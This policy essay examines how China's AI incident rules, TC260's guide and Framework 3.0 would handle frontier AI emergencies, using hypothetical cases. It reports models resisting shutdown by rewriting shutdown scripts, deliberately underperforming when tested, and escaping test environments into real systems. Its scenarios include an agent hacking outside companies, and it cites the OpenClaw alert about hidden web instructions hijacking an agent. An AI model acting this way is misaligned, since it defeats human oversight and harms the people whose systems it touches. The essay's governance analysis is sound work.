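The closest thing China has to an AI emergency plan is a guide by TC260, which works under the CAC. TC260 adopted the guide on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. It is for companies that offer generative AI services and for the departments that respond to incidents.

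The guide sorts incidents into ten categories: malware, cyberattacks, data security, information content, equipment failure, improper operation, security weaknesses, abnormal behaviour, force majeure and everything else. These categories come from an existing cybersecurity standard, GB/T 20986-2023, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025).

Most of what the guide adds about AI concerns three of them, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the social enterprise Concordia AI.

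| Category | Examples for generative AI |
|---|---|
| Information content | Illegal or harmful output, including hacking and data theft techniques |
| Data security | Leaks, tampering and poisoned training data |
| Cyberattacks | Tampering with a model, or flooding a service with traffic until it fails |

An incident's severity depends on the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses, and the harm to society, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Incidents range from level 1 (especially serious) to level 4 (ordinary). For example, AI-generated misinformation on a scale that threatens national security is level 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is level 2.

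The cyber standards that the guide builds on do not simply add up the factors. Under the 2007 edition of the parent standard, an incident reached the top grade if it caused especially severe losses in an especially important system or had an especially large effect on society. The misinformation example seems to follow the same logic, because a false rumour can reach level 1 without damaging any servers.

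Suppose an attacker tricks a popular chatbot into revealing the conversations of two million users, many of them about their health. This is a data security incident, although it could also count as a cyberattack. The service is important because so many people use it, and the data is sensitive. The company's losses may be modest if it fixes the flaw within a day, but the harm to users is considerable and irreversible. The guide's example points to level 2, a serious incident.

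The reporting measures might give a lower grade. Two million people is above their threshold for a relatively serious incident but far below the 100 million needed for the top grade. The company has to report within four hours in either case, but the province has to pass the report to the CAC within an hour only if the incident is serious.

Under the guide, providers should immediately report incidents at level 3 or above, while level 4 incidents go through routine reporting. Providers should also contain the damage, for example by suspending the service or retraining the model. Before an incident, they should set up a response team, hold drills, keep lists of risky keywords, and automatically monitor the model's inputs and outputs.

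The emergency guide is not binding. A January 2026 draft in the same series of practice guides describes the guides as technical documents that spread knowledge of standards and offer practical guidance. Ignoring the emergency guide is not in itself illegal, but a company that does so may still break the reporting measures or the CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI, which the guide is meant to help carry out.

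Those 2023 rules require providers whose services could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt research and internal use. A frontier AI incident could easily happen before release, while a developer is still training or testing the model. The reporting measures would still apply if the model damaged a network, but the AI-specific rules would not.

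Registration also gives officials only limited assurance. The public security ministry's cybersecurity bureau called it an entry procedure and "not proof of safety" in findings published on 6 December, after police across the country inspected registered models and services in 2026. The bureau found that most operators had focused on reducing wrong outputs and could not show that they controlled how people used their models' outputs and data.

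It also warned companies that build apps on someone else's registered model that they need their own registration and assessment. That helps settle who must act when such an app causes harm, since the app's operator cannot simply refer the police to the company that made the model. A company that cannot prove it has followed its own safety rules may have those rules used against it, so a firm that copies TC260's guide into its handbook but never holds a drill could be worse off than if it had not copied the guide.

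### The amended Cybersecurity Law

China amended its Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Article 20 is the first provision of the law to mention AI. It commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight.

The article is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity and, as AI Safety in China points out, creates no new duties for AI developers. Regulators can cite it when they write more specific rules. It neither requires anyone to report an AI incident nor names who would command the response.

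Two other amendments could matter more in an emergency. One raised the maximum fines, and the other extended the law to any conduct abroad that endangers China's network security, where previously the conduct had to harm critical infrastructure. In serious cases the authorities can freeze the assets of those responsible. Beijing could therefore use the law against those behind an AI-assisted attack from another country, once it had identified them.

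### Framework 3.0

TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, after publishing the first in 2024 and the second in 2025. It prepared the third version under the CAC's guidance with a research academy and the CAC's data and technology centre, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compared the first version of the framework to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual, with measures such as kill switches and ways to return a model to an earlier version. The third version pays much more attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. It also tells companies to match their safety measures to the level of risk and to have emergency procedures for detecting, locating and dealing with problems,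 according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

The Framework grades an AI system's risks by the scenario in which people use it, how intelligent it is, and how widely people use it. An AI that helps run a power grid would rank above one that recommends films, and a capable agent with 100 million users would rank above the same agent used in one office.

The risk class differs from the incident grade, the warning level and the response level because it ranks a system before anything has gone wrong. This avoids one weakness of grading by harm already done, since a dangerous system ranks high even if it has harmed no one. But a high risk class does not trigger a warning or move command to a higher level of government. An official who receives an alarming report about a high-risk model still has to grade the event, which may not have caused any damage yet.

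The Framework addresses loss of control, which the emergency guide does not mention. One of the Framework's five principles is "preventing loss of control", and its aim is to keep AI under human control at all times. The risks it lists as coming from the models themselves include taking system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions.

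TC260 bases this on reported cases. Some models that were told to shut down rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. In other cases, models trying to improve their test scores exploited flaws in the test environment to escape it and break into real systems. TC260 also says in the preface that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and asks whether people will still be able to foresee and control its pace and direction.

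The Framework also covers agents that start a cyberattack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. The worst outcome TC260 expects is large cyber incidents that come without warning. The emergency system's four warning colours are poorly suited to such incidents because they apply only to dangers that officials can foresee. A useful warning of an autonomous attack might have to come months earlier, when tests first show that a model can carry one out, but no Chinese rule sets a warning level for a test result.

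Like the emergency guide, the Framework is not binding. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the second version as a useful indication of how China's policy community thinks about AI risks, and a possible preview of standards and regulations. In an interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said regulators could use the third version as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Much of China's AI regulation works this way, so developers have reason to read the Framework closely. But it is more useful for routine supervision than during an incident, when a duty officer needs to know whom to phone and who is in charge.

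### What the leadership has asked for

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called on China to "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI, in the translation by Zhang and colleagues. The State Council then promised tiered management and a rapid response for new technologies such as AI in a white paper on national security.

Seventeen months later, Framework 3.0 still called for work towards a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The wording closely follows Xi's and suggests that TC260 thought most of the system had yet to be built.

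In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in a magazine published by the CAC that China should quickly create a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarised the article. Chen warned that hostile forces were using generative AI to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale, and called this a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". Chen also wrote that AI was making it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems and to write malicious software.

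Xi and Chen may have been asking for different things. A system to stop political rumours would need filters and police to find the people behind the rumours, and China already has much of this. An emergency system for a model that had escaped human control would need engineers who could shut it down and officials willing to tell the public. The published part of the National Emergency Plan does not list Chen's ministry among the lead departments, although the ministry's interest in AI is plainly growing.

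China does not appear to have issued a dedicated emergency plan for AI or passed a general AI law by early December 2026. Experts were still proposing draft AI laws in October, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who wrote two earlier drafts, had joined industry figures in a *Science* article that recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of the extreme risks of misuse.

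Only legislation can give a province the power to shut a data centre or protect an engineer who reports a danger, and a government will want both settled before an incident. There is a fair argument for waiting to legislate, because guidance is easier to keep current. TC260 can update its guidance every year, while the infectious disease law took five years to revise. An AI law passed in 2024 might have dealt mainly with chatbots and left out agents.

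China is also promoting its approach abroad. In August 2026 its industry ministry and other bodies submitted a revised draft on managing generative AI incidents to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology (ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026)).

### Harms that fit the cyber categories badly

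The cyber rules work best when AI damages computers or data. Many of the worst harms AI could cause would not involve such damage, and other departments would handle them under the National Emergency Plan.

| Harm | Likely type of emergency | What the category misses |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a pathogen | Public health, or public security if officials treat it as terrorism | The model, which may go on helping others |
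| An AI-controlled machine kills factory workers | Workplace accident | The same fault in other factories |
| Trading agents set off a financial panic | Public security | The public's need for a warning, which the law does not require here |
| A model copies itself to outside servers but damages nothing | Cyber incident, probably of a low grade | What the model might do next |

Biological misuse fits these rules worst. Suppose a chatbot gives one user detailed help with growing a dangerous virus, and the company discovers this the next day. The nearest category in TC260's guide is information content, since the guide treats hacking instructions as harmful content. But officials developed content rules for material that spreads, such as rumours and banned videos, and this private conversation has reached only one person. The service is still running, the business has lost nothing, and society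 has not yet suffered harm. Of the guide's three factors, only the importance of the service could raise the incident's level much, and an assessor could reasonably call the incident ordinary.

If people later fall ill, the health authorities take charge. They would look for an infected animal or traveller, and might not think to ask an AI company. The company may not connect a conversation in its logs with a cluster of fevers in another province. The general duty to report emergencies would help only if the company recognised the conversation as an emergency.

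Officials know about this risk. Earlier versions of the Framework covered AI that helps people obtain knowledge of biological and chemical weapons, and Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had raised concerns about the combination of AI and biology. But officials have not published a rule for who should notify whom. Zhang and colleagues concede that current Chinese measures mainly address harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes.

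Loss of control is also hard to rate for severity. If a model gets out of a test and copies itself to rented servers, an assessor could use the "abnormal behaviour" category, which in the parent standard is meant for things like unusual access and traffic. The severity rating would then depend on losses and social harm, and on the first day there may be none. Local officials would still have to report at once under the plan's rule on events that may get worse, but only if someone persuades them that an incident with no victims could become serious.

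Open-weight models are harder to contain because anyone can download and run them. The emergency guide relies on the provider to suspend the service or retrain the model. A company in Hangzhou could take its chatbot offline within minutes of a call from the CAC, but copies on other people's computers would keep running. Framework 3.0 acknowledges that developers cannot repair every copy and that users can remove open models' safety mechanisms.

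## How a frontier AI incident would be escalated and announced

No public record shows a frontier AI incident moving through China's emergency system from a developer to the top leadership. The two cases below are therefore hypothetical. They apply existing rules to events their drafters mostly did not have in mind.

In the tables, "required" means that a law, regulation or official plan demands the step. "Likely" means that officials or companies have acted this way in similar situations or have strong reasons to. "Unknown" means that neither the published rules nor past practice is enough to tell.

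### Case one: an agent leaves its test

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou is testing an unreleased AI agent on hacking exercises. A mistake in the network settings lets the agent reach the internet at 2 am, and it searches other companies' systems for anything that might help it finish the exercises. It enters the systems of a software firm in Jiangsu, a parcel company in Guangdong and a power company in Sichuan, and copies files from all three. US developers disclosed several comparable incidents in 2026, and in one of them the targeted company could not tell who was attacking it, according to a state television report carried in Shangyou News' *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？*.

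The parcel company notices strange logins at 8:30 am and the power company does at 9:00, but the software firm in Jiangsu notices nothing. At 9:30 an engineer at the developer finds the traffic in the agent's logs.

| By | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 9:40 | The developer stops the agent and keeps its logs | Likely; TC260's emergency guide recommends containment but does not bind |
| 10:00 | The power company, as critical infrastructure, reports to its sector's department and the police | Required if the incident is relatively serious or worse |
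| 10:30 | That department tells the CAC and the public security ministry | Required if serious or worse |
| 12:30 | The parcel company reports to Guangdong's cyberspace office | Required if relatively serious or worse |
| 13:30 | Guangdong tells the CAC | Required if serious or worse |
| 13:30 | The developer reports to Zhejiang's cyberspace office | Likely; whether the rules require it is unknown |
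| 14:30 | Zhejiang tells the CAC | Required if serious or worse |
| Afternoon | Someone tells the software firm in Jiangsu | Likely, but who would do it is unknown |
| Same day | The CAC informs the central leadership | Likely; central approval is required only for a level I response |
| Next morning | The companies that noticed report the intrusions to local police as crimes | Required within 24 hours |

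The agent runs for seven and a half hours before anyone at the developer notices, while the slowest report takes five hours to reach the CAC. Reporting deadlines start at discovery, so better monitoring of tests would save more time than shorter deadlines.

The developer's report matters most because only the developer's logs show that the three intrusions are connected, but the legal basis for requiring that report is the weakest. The reporting measures cover harm to networks, and the agent harmed other companies' networks. A regulator could argue that the agent also broke through the developer's own isolation, which would make the escape an incident on the developer's network too. Nobody has publicly tested either reading.

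A careful company would probably report anyway, since prompt and honest reporting can reduce its penalty. But on the first morning the police can't easily distinguish an agent acting alone from an employee using it to hack competitors. Reporting the escape may therefore make an employee a suspect, which gives the company a reason to delay for a few more hours and say it is still checking.

Framework 3.0 proposes giving every agent its own identity and credentials. Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University, told state television that this would help investigators trace which agents took part in an event. The credentials would help with tracing inside the developer's own systems, but an agent that breaks into a parcel company's systems may well not use them there.

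The companies first estimate the incident's severity themselves to decide whether a reporting deadline applies, and the authorities that receive their reports can revise the estimate. Suppose the agent copied only source code, with no personal data, and each of the three companies spends 300,000 yuan on repairs. The combined cost is 900,000 yuan, far below the 5 million yuan that would make an incident relatively serious. All three intrusions could then rank as ordinary, and only the 24-hour police report would clearly apply.

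Under the published tests, an incident does not get a higher grade because a machine chose its own targets, although that is the most alarming fact in the case. Officials could still raise the grade under the rule on events that may get worse, but somebody in Zhejiang would have to argue that a small theft of code could be an early sign of something much larger. If the intrusion threatened the power supply in Sichuan, the argument would be easy to make and the grade would rise quickly.

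**Who commands.** Territorial responsibility would fall to Zhejiang, where the agent ran, and to the three provinces where it did damage. If the developer rented servers in Guizhou, a fifth province would have authority over the building that houses them. In an ordinary incident, each province would handle its own part. The CAC is the lead department for coordination, but the published rules do not specify who leads when several provinces each have a small share of one incident.

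In practice the CAC would probably phone the developer directly, and the developer would do what it asked. The company needs the CAC's approval to release its models, so the agency has plenty of influence over it without formally taking command. Guangdong and Sichuan would deal with the companies in their own provinces and wait for information from Zhejiang.

**When the top leadership hears of it.** Only the central authorities can start a level I response, so they must know of any incident at that level. For lower-level incidents, no published deadline covers when the CAC must tell the leadership. Same-day notice is likely, because the CAC is also the office of a Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, and its officials would not want him to learn from someone else that an AI agent was inside a power company. But notice could take longer. In 2020, the first Politburo Standing Committee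 meeting on the Covid outbreak that the Party has acknowledged came a week after national health experts arrived in Wuhan.

Nobody has to wait for Beijing before stopping the agent. The developer can cut its network access in minutes. If the agent has already copied itself to rented servers elsewhere, the priority is to reach the companies that own them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these companies monitor their servers for signs of such copying, with help from the authorities.

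### Case two: a dangerous model that is already public

A Chinese developer released the weights of a model three months ago, and people have downloaded it 200,000 times. Researchers at a university in Shanghai now find that it gives serious help with biological weapons by guiding people with little training past mistakes that usually stop them. Nobody has fallen ill, and there is no sign that anyone has tried to use the model this way.

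A grade based on harm is nearly useless here because there are no deaths, losses or broken systems. The incident may be graded below the theft of the parcel company's files.

Territorial responsibility is also hard to apply, because the developer is in one city, the researchers are in another, and the copies are on computers around the world. The county where the developer has its office can send officials there, but they can't recall a file that has been downloaded 200,000 times. The plan lets authorities raise the response level "decisively" for unlikely but extreme dangers, but even a level I response in one district of Hangzhou would leave every copy running.

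The cyber categories fit no better, because the model works as its developer built it and no network has failed.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The researchers tell the developer | Likely |
| The researchers tell the authorities | Required if the finding counts as a sign of a coming emergency, which is unknown |
| The developer tells the provincial cyberspace office | Likely; the cyber measures do not clearly require it |
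| A local government tells its superior and areas at risk | Required if it thinks a serious event is possible |
| Someone assigns an incident grade | Unknown |
| The CAC brings in the health, police and state security authorities | Likely, but the order and the leader are unknown |
| The developer withdraws the official download | Likely |
| The central leadership decides what to tell the public | Likely |

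Which department handles the incident affects every later step. The CAC would treat it as a problem with a model, the National Health Commission as a possible outbreak, and the police as possible terrorism. If officials classify it as a public security incident, the general duty to warn the public no longer applies.

China also has a Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, which covers bioterrorism and biological weapons. It created a coordination mechanism among ministries and makes each member responsible for major biosecurity warnings in its own field. The mechanism gives the central authorities a forum for this case, which the cyber rules do not. But the law does not mention AI models or specify which ministry a researcher should contact about a worrying test result.

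The most useful measures are probably outside the AI industry. Suppliers of custom DNA could check orders more closely, and hospitals could watch for unusual infections. The CAC runs neither group, so quick contact between ministries matters more here than quick reporting up the hierarchy. But nearly all the deadlines in Chinese emergency law apply to upward reports.

Experts also need to check the finding before anyone acts. A model that answers questions about viruses correctly may add little to what a textbook already offers. Zhang and colleagues recommend "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. These studies take time and need specialists, so officials have to decide what to do in the meantime.

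### Who may warn the public

Cities cannot issue cyber warnings, so a mayor of Hangzhou who kept quiet about case one could fairly give the same defence as Wuhan's mayor in 2020, who said that a local government needed authorisation before it could disclose information.

| Who | Formal position | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | No official warnings; can inform customers and affected companies | Can alert all three companies at once | Can withdraw the model and explain why |
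| A province | Blue, yellow and orange cyber warnings for its own area | Zhejiang can warn Zhejiang, but the victims are elsewhere | Of little use against a file with worldwide copies |
| The CAC | Red warnings, and warnings that cover several provinces | The clearest authority | Can warn about the model, though not with authority on disease |
| The national computer emergency team | Technical risk notices, by practice | Likely to speak first | Could advise on the model, but lacks the biology |
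| The industry ministry | Cyber warnings below red for its own sector; notices through its vulnerability database | Likely to advise technology companies | Possible if it treats the danger as a product flaw |
| The state security ministry | No lead role in the published national plan | Likely to speak only if it suspects foreign involvement | Likely to be involved; a public statement is unknown |

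The emergency law does not prohibit the developer in case one from phoning the three companies. The developer should do this first, because the software firm in Jiangsu still does not know it has a problem. A public post with technical details is riskier because of the Cybersecurity Law's disclosure rules.

Who makes the official announcement depends on the incident's grade. If case one reached the serious grade and had a large effect on society, the Zhejiang government or the central department leading the response would announce it. If it stayed at the ordinary grade, local authorities would be responsible for the announcement, but they might reasonably think that the CAC should make it.

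### The OpenClaw warnings

China's best precedent for warning the public about an AI agent is the case of OpenClaw in early 2026. OpenClaw is open-source software that operates a computer for its user. Chinese users adopted it so quickly that the main cloud companies offered one-click installation.

The industry ministry warned about the OpenClaw agent in February, after finding users who ran it with inadequate security settings, according to StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw’s Security Risks*. The ministry issued the notice through its vulnerability database. According to Zhang and colleagues, the ministry described "blurred trust boundaries" and warned that misleading instructions, faulty settings or a malicious takeover could lead the agent to act without authorisation.

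On 10 March the national computer emergency team, known as CNCERT, followed with a risk notice of its own. CNCERT works under the CAC. It called the agent's default security settings "extremely fragile", China Daily (2026) reported. The Chinese text, in Huanqiu's *国家互联网应急中心发布关于OpenClaw安全应用的风险提示*, lists four dangers:

- hidden instructions on a web page could trick the agent into giving away the keys to a user's system
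- the agent could misunderstand its user and delete emails or important production data
- malicious plug-ins could steal keys or install back doors
- attackers could exploit known flaws to take control, which in finance or energy might paralyse a whole business system

The second danger is the closest to loss of control because it involves no attacker. CNCERT wrote that serious security risks had already appeared, so its notice came after the first problems but before any disaster.

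On 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China published security guidelines on OpenClaw for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). The state-backed AI Industry Alliance told organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut down risky behaviour as soon as they found it.

These notices show that national technical bodies can warn the public about an AI agent without waiting for a catastrophe. CNCERT called its notice a *fengxian tishi*, or "risk alert", and its title gave no warning colour. This type of notice resembles the health risk alerts that disease control centres may now publish, and it avoids the argument over who may declare a formal warning. It would work well for case one, because CNCERT could list the signs of intrusion in a notice and companies could start searching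 for them that afternoon.

The OpenClaw case is weaker evidence of what would happen if the agent came from a leading Chinese company, because nobody in Hangzhou or Beijing had to admit that a national champion had made a mistake. It is unknown whether CNCERT would name a Chinese developer on the first day.

Regulators also moved quietly to restrict OpenClaw at state-owned firms and government agencies, according to a March Reuters report cited by Zhang and colleagues. The public learned of this from unnamed sources. Other users received advice instead, which may be sensible because the state can give orders to its own offices more easily than to millions of users. In a more dangerous case, treating the two groups differently could leave the public with a milder account than the one officials were acting on.

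Several bodies issued statements within about seven weeks, and no single agency was clearly in charge of public messaging. TC260 has since published a 90-page report on agents that maps 11 threats and proposes eight standards. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) interprets this as a move from ad hoc warnings towards a more systematic approach. Standards should reduce the number of badly configured agents, but they won't establish which agency makes the announcement when one escapes control.

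### What someone risks by speaking first

Suppose the engineer in Hangzhou posts at 10 am that the company's agent has broken into a power company. The engineer believes the post is true, so it should not count as deliberately false information under the Emergency Response Law, even if it names the wrong company.

The police would act long before a court considered this, as they did with Li Wenliang in Wuhan. They could also ask whether the post broke the rules on disclosing attacks. If the post described the power company's systems, the secrecy law might apply. The employer could dismiss the engineer for breaching confidentiality, whatever the police decided.

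A report to the authorities is much safer, but if only eight people on a team had access to the logs, the person who reported may be identified within hours despite a promise of confidentiality. The new health laws protect people whose good-faith reports of disease prove wrong, but no rule gives the same protection for reports about an AI model.

The Shanghai researchers in case two have to decide how much of their test to publish. The full test may teach others how to get the same help from the model, but if they publish only the conclusion, the developer can call it unproven and local police may have no way to judge whether it is right. The disclosure rules deal with flaws in computer products, and it is unknown whether a dangerous ability counts as a "vulnerability" under them.

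Officials could delay the researchers but probably could not keep the danger secret. Because the weights are public, a laboratory in London or Singapore could run the same test and publish the results within a week. Foreign researchers could then force officials to respond, much as Thailand's first Covid-19 case did in 2020. In the first case, nobody abroad has the logs, so the developer's own staff are almost the only people who could reveal the danger.

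### Telling other countries

China is required by treaty to notify the World Health Organization of certain outbreaks. No comparable treaty covers AI incidents, and under China's cyber reporting measures, information goes only to Chinese authorities.

Without a set channel, notice between countries can be slow and informal. Shangyou News reports that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026, and that the company told Australia only on 10 September, by emailing a public mailbox. The delay was more than ten weeks, even though the United States and Australia are close allies.

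On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York an alert system for AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The talks did not cover export controls on chips. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) explains that the proposal concerned incidents that threaten national security.

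Six days later both governments announced an AI dialogue and an agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The two statements, printed side by side in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese text has "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

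The name "incident channel" could cover a laboratory accident like case one or a military mistake. A commentary in Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) links the channel to a CNN report that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship in spring 2026, after an AI-written analysis wrongly identified nuclear parts on board, before a senior analyst stopped the operation. The commentary bases this link on the dates, and neither government has confirmed it. If the link is real, the channel's main purpose may be to prevent clashes between armed forces, and handling a developer's escaped agent would be secondary.

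Little is known about who would use the channel. Bessent leads on the US side, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met him at the September talks. According to Huxiu's commentary, no Chinese body had clearly taken responsibility for the channel, and the two sides had not agreed on who decides whether an incident is a serious enough threat. In November Bessent called for a way for each government to alert the other quickly if one of its own country's models caused a serious incident. Public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

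A province or a developer almost certainly could not use the line directly. The CAC, the foreign ministry or He's office could plausibly handle the Chinese end, but each would probably need approval from the central leadership. A "prompt" warning to Washington would then depend on how quickly the CAC escalates the incident to the central leadership, the one step inside China that has no published deadline.

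In case one, with no American victim, Chinese leaders would have little reason to call Washington. In case two they would have a much better reason, because Americans have the model too. They may still hesitate, since they would be telling a competitor that a leading Chinese model is dangerous and might give Washington grounds to ban other Chinese models. But US laboratories can run the same tests, so silence would delay the discovery only briefly and would damage trust once the Americans found out.

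*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) stresses that the Chinese and US governments need to talk regularly before they face an emergency. A duty officer who has never used the line between them will probably spend the first hour finding out who is allowed to use it. On 28 September, Xinhua quoted the Chinese foreign ministry as calling the United Nations the main channel for AI governance and saying China was also willing to talk through its dialogue with the United States. In case two, a wider notice makes sense because the copies are in more than two countries.

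### Who should decide, and how early

The argument for central control is strong in case one. Officials in Guangdong see a theft, officials in Sichuan see a threat to their power supply, and only a national body is likely to receive both reports. Few provincial offices have staff who can assess a frontier model, and Zhejiang's government has a financial interest in the developer's reputation.

But experts in Beijing know only what the developer shows them. TC260 concedes in Framework 3.0 that outsiders struggle to examine the safety mechanisms of closed models, because companies design these mechanisms alone and do not disclose their rules. National experts had a similar problem in Wuhan, where they relied on the local officials they were meant to check. Zeng proposes neutral testing bodies that would sit between companies and government and could find problems the companies had missed. To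 help the central authorities in an emergency, these bodies would need access to the model beforehand.

Local knowledge matters most in the first hour. The engineers know which process to stop, and Hangzhou officials can reach the building before officials in Beijing have worked out whom to call. The best counterargument is that local people have an advantage only in stopping an agent, which is a separate job from judging its wider danger.

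A sensible division of authority would let the developer stop the agent and call the victims without permission, have the province secure the logs, and leave grading the incident and issuing national warnings to the CAC. It would also let the province release the basic facts itself if the CAC had published nothing after, say, six hours. Otherwise, if the central government said nothing, no one below it could speak either, as happened in the week before 20 January 2020.

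The cost of a false alarm depends on what people have to do in response. Suppose the CAC suspects that the agent entered other companies too. It could ask 10,000 companies to search their logs, which would cost 2,000 yuan each, or 20 million yuan in total. If the search would prevent 200 million yuan in losses when there were other intrusions, the request is worth making whenever the chance of such intrusions is above 10 percent. Ordering those companies to disconnect for a day would cost far more, so the CAC would need much better evidence.

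People who hear too many alarms stop listening, and a regulator that wrongly accuses a company may destroy it. Officials can reduce both problems by stating how sure they are and correcting the notice quickly. At noon on the first day, a message such as "Check for these logins; the cause is still unknown" would be both honest and useful.

Case two is the exception, because a public warning could increase the danger. Naming the model would tell anyone who wants a biological weapon which file to download. Until the main download sites remove the weights, privately warning those sites, DNA suppliers and health authorities seems better than holding a press conference. Officials could then keep postponing the announcement indefinitely, so they should set a publication date when they decide to wait, and publish earlier if the finding leaks.

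### Commitments made in advance

Both cases depend on someone deciding, under pressure, that an event with little visible harm is serious. Zhang and colleagues propose making part of that decision in advance by having China require frontier developers to adopt frontier safety policies. These are written commitments to take specified measures if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous capability.

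The basic form is "if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place". A policy names the abilities that would be dangerous, such as help with biological weapons or escape from human control. It sets thresholds, commits the company to test whether a model has reached them, and lists the company's response at each one. Milder responses include stricter filters and limited access. At higher thresholds, the company might withhold the model.

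Anthropic's policy shows how this can work under uncertainty. In May 2025 the company turned on stronger protections for a new model, without waiting for harm, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

China could add this to its existing system without a new law. A 2025 national standard requires providers to keep certain documents and test a model against 31 security risks before offering it to the public. Zhang and colleagues would also require a safety policy and tests for catastrophic risks, and approval to register the model would depend on both. At a minimum, the policy would have to set several thresholds above the current model's abilities, so that the company had a plan ready before a model reached them.

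The idea has some support in China. A February 2024 draft of the same requirements told providers to pay attention to models that might copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Companies have moved more slowly. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues found that none had done so. Five of the other 17 signatories had not either.

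The proposal would help most in case two. Once a developer has released the weights, every later option is poor, so a biological test before release is more useful than any reporting deadline afterwards. A failed test would also give officials a definite result to act on before anyone had died.

Some foreign rules already base reporting on risk. California requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. China's one-hour and four-hour limits are much shorter, but they apply only after something has harmed a network. California's rule might not cover case two either, because the danger there is serious but not clearly imminent. A reporting threshold tied to a test result would cover it.

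The proposal would apply too late to help in case one, because the Hangzhou agent was still being tested and its developer did not yet have to register it. A safety policy would also have to cover internal testing, with rules on network access and on who monitors the agent overnight. Zhang and colleagues support measures for the research stage, but the registration requirement alone would not enforce them.

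The strongest objection is that companies would be testing their own systems. A developer that has to delay a profitable release after a bad result has a reason to test less rigorously, much as a mayor has a reason to undercount deaths. Outside testers would help if they could choose their own tests. Zhang and colleagues accept that their proposal depends on good evaluations and honest companies, and that it works less well for dangers nobody has thought to test for.

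Companies can also change voluntary promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to put such commitments into binding rules. That seems right, although officials may keep enforcing a fixed threshold after models become dangerous in ways it doesn't cover.

A safety policy would still not settle who is in command. It could require a developer to call the CAC when a model crosses a threshold, but someone at the CAC would then need the authority to bring in the health commission, alert the provinces and decide what to tell the public. Zhang and colleagues recommend dedicated channels between developers and government, and regular exercises based on past incidents and near misses. An exercise on case two would be a good start, because participants would have to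 agree on which ministry should take the first call.
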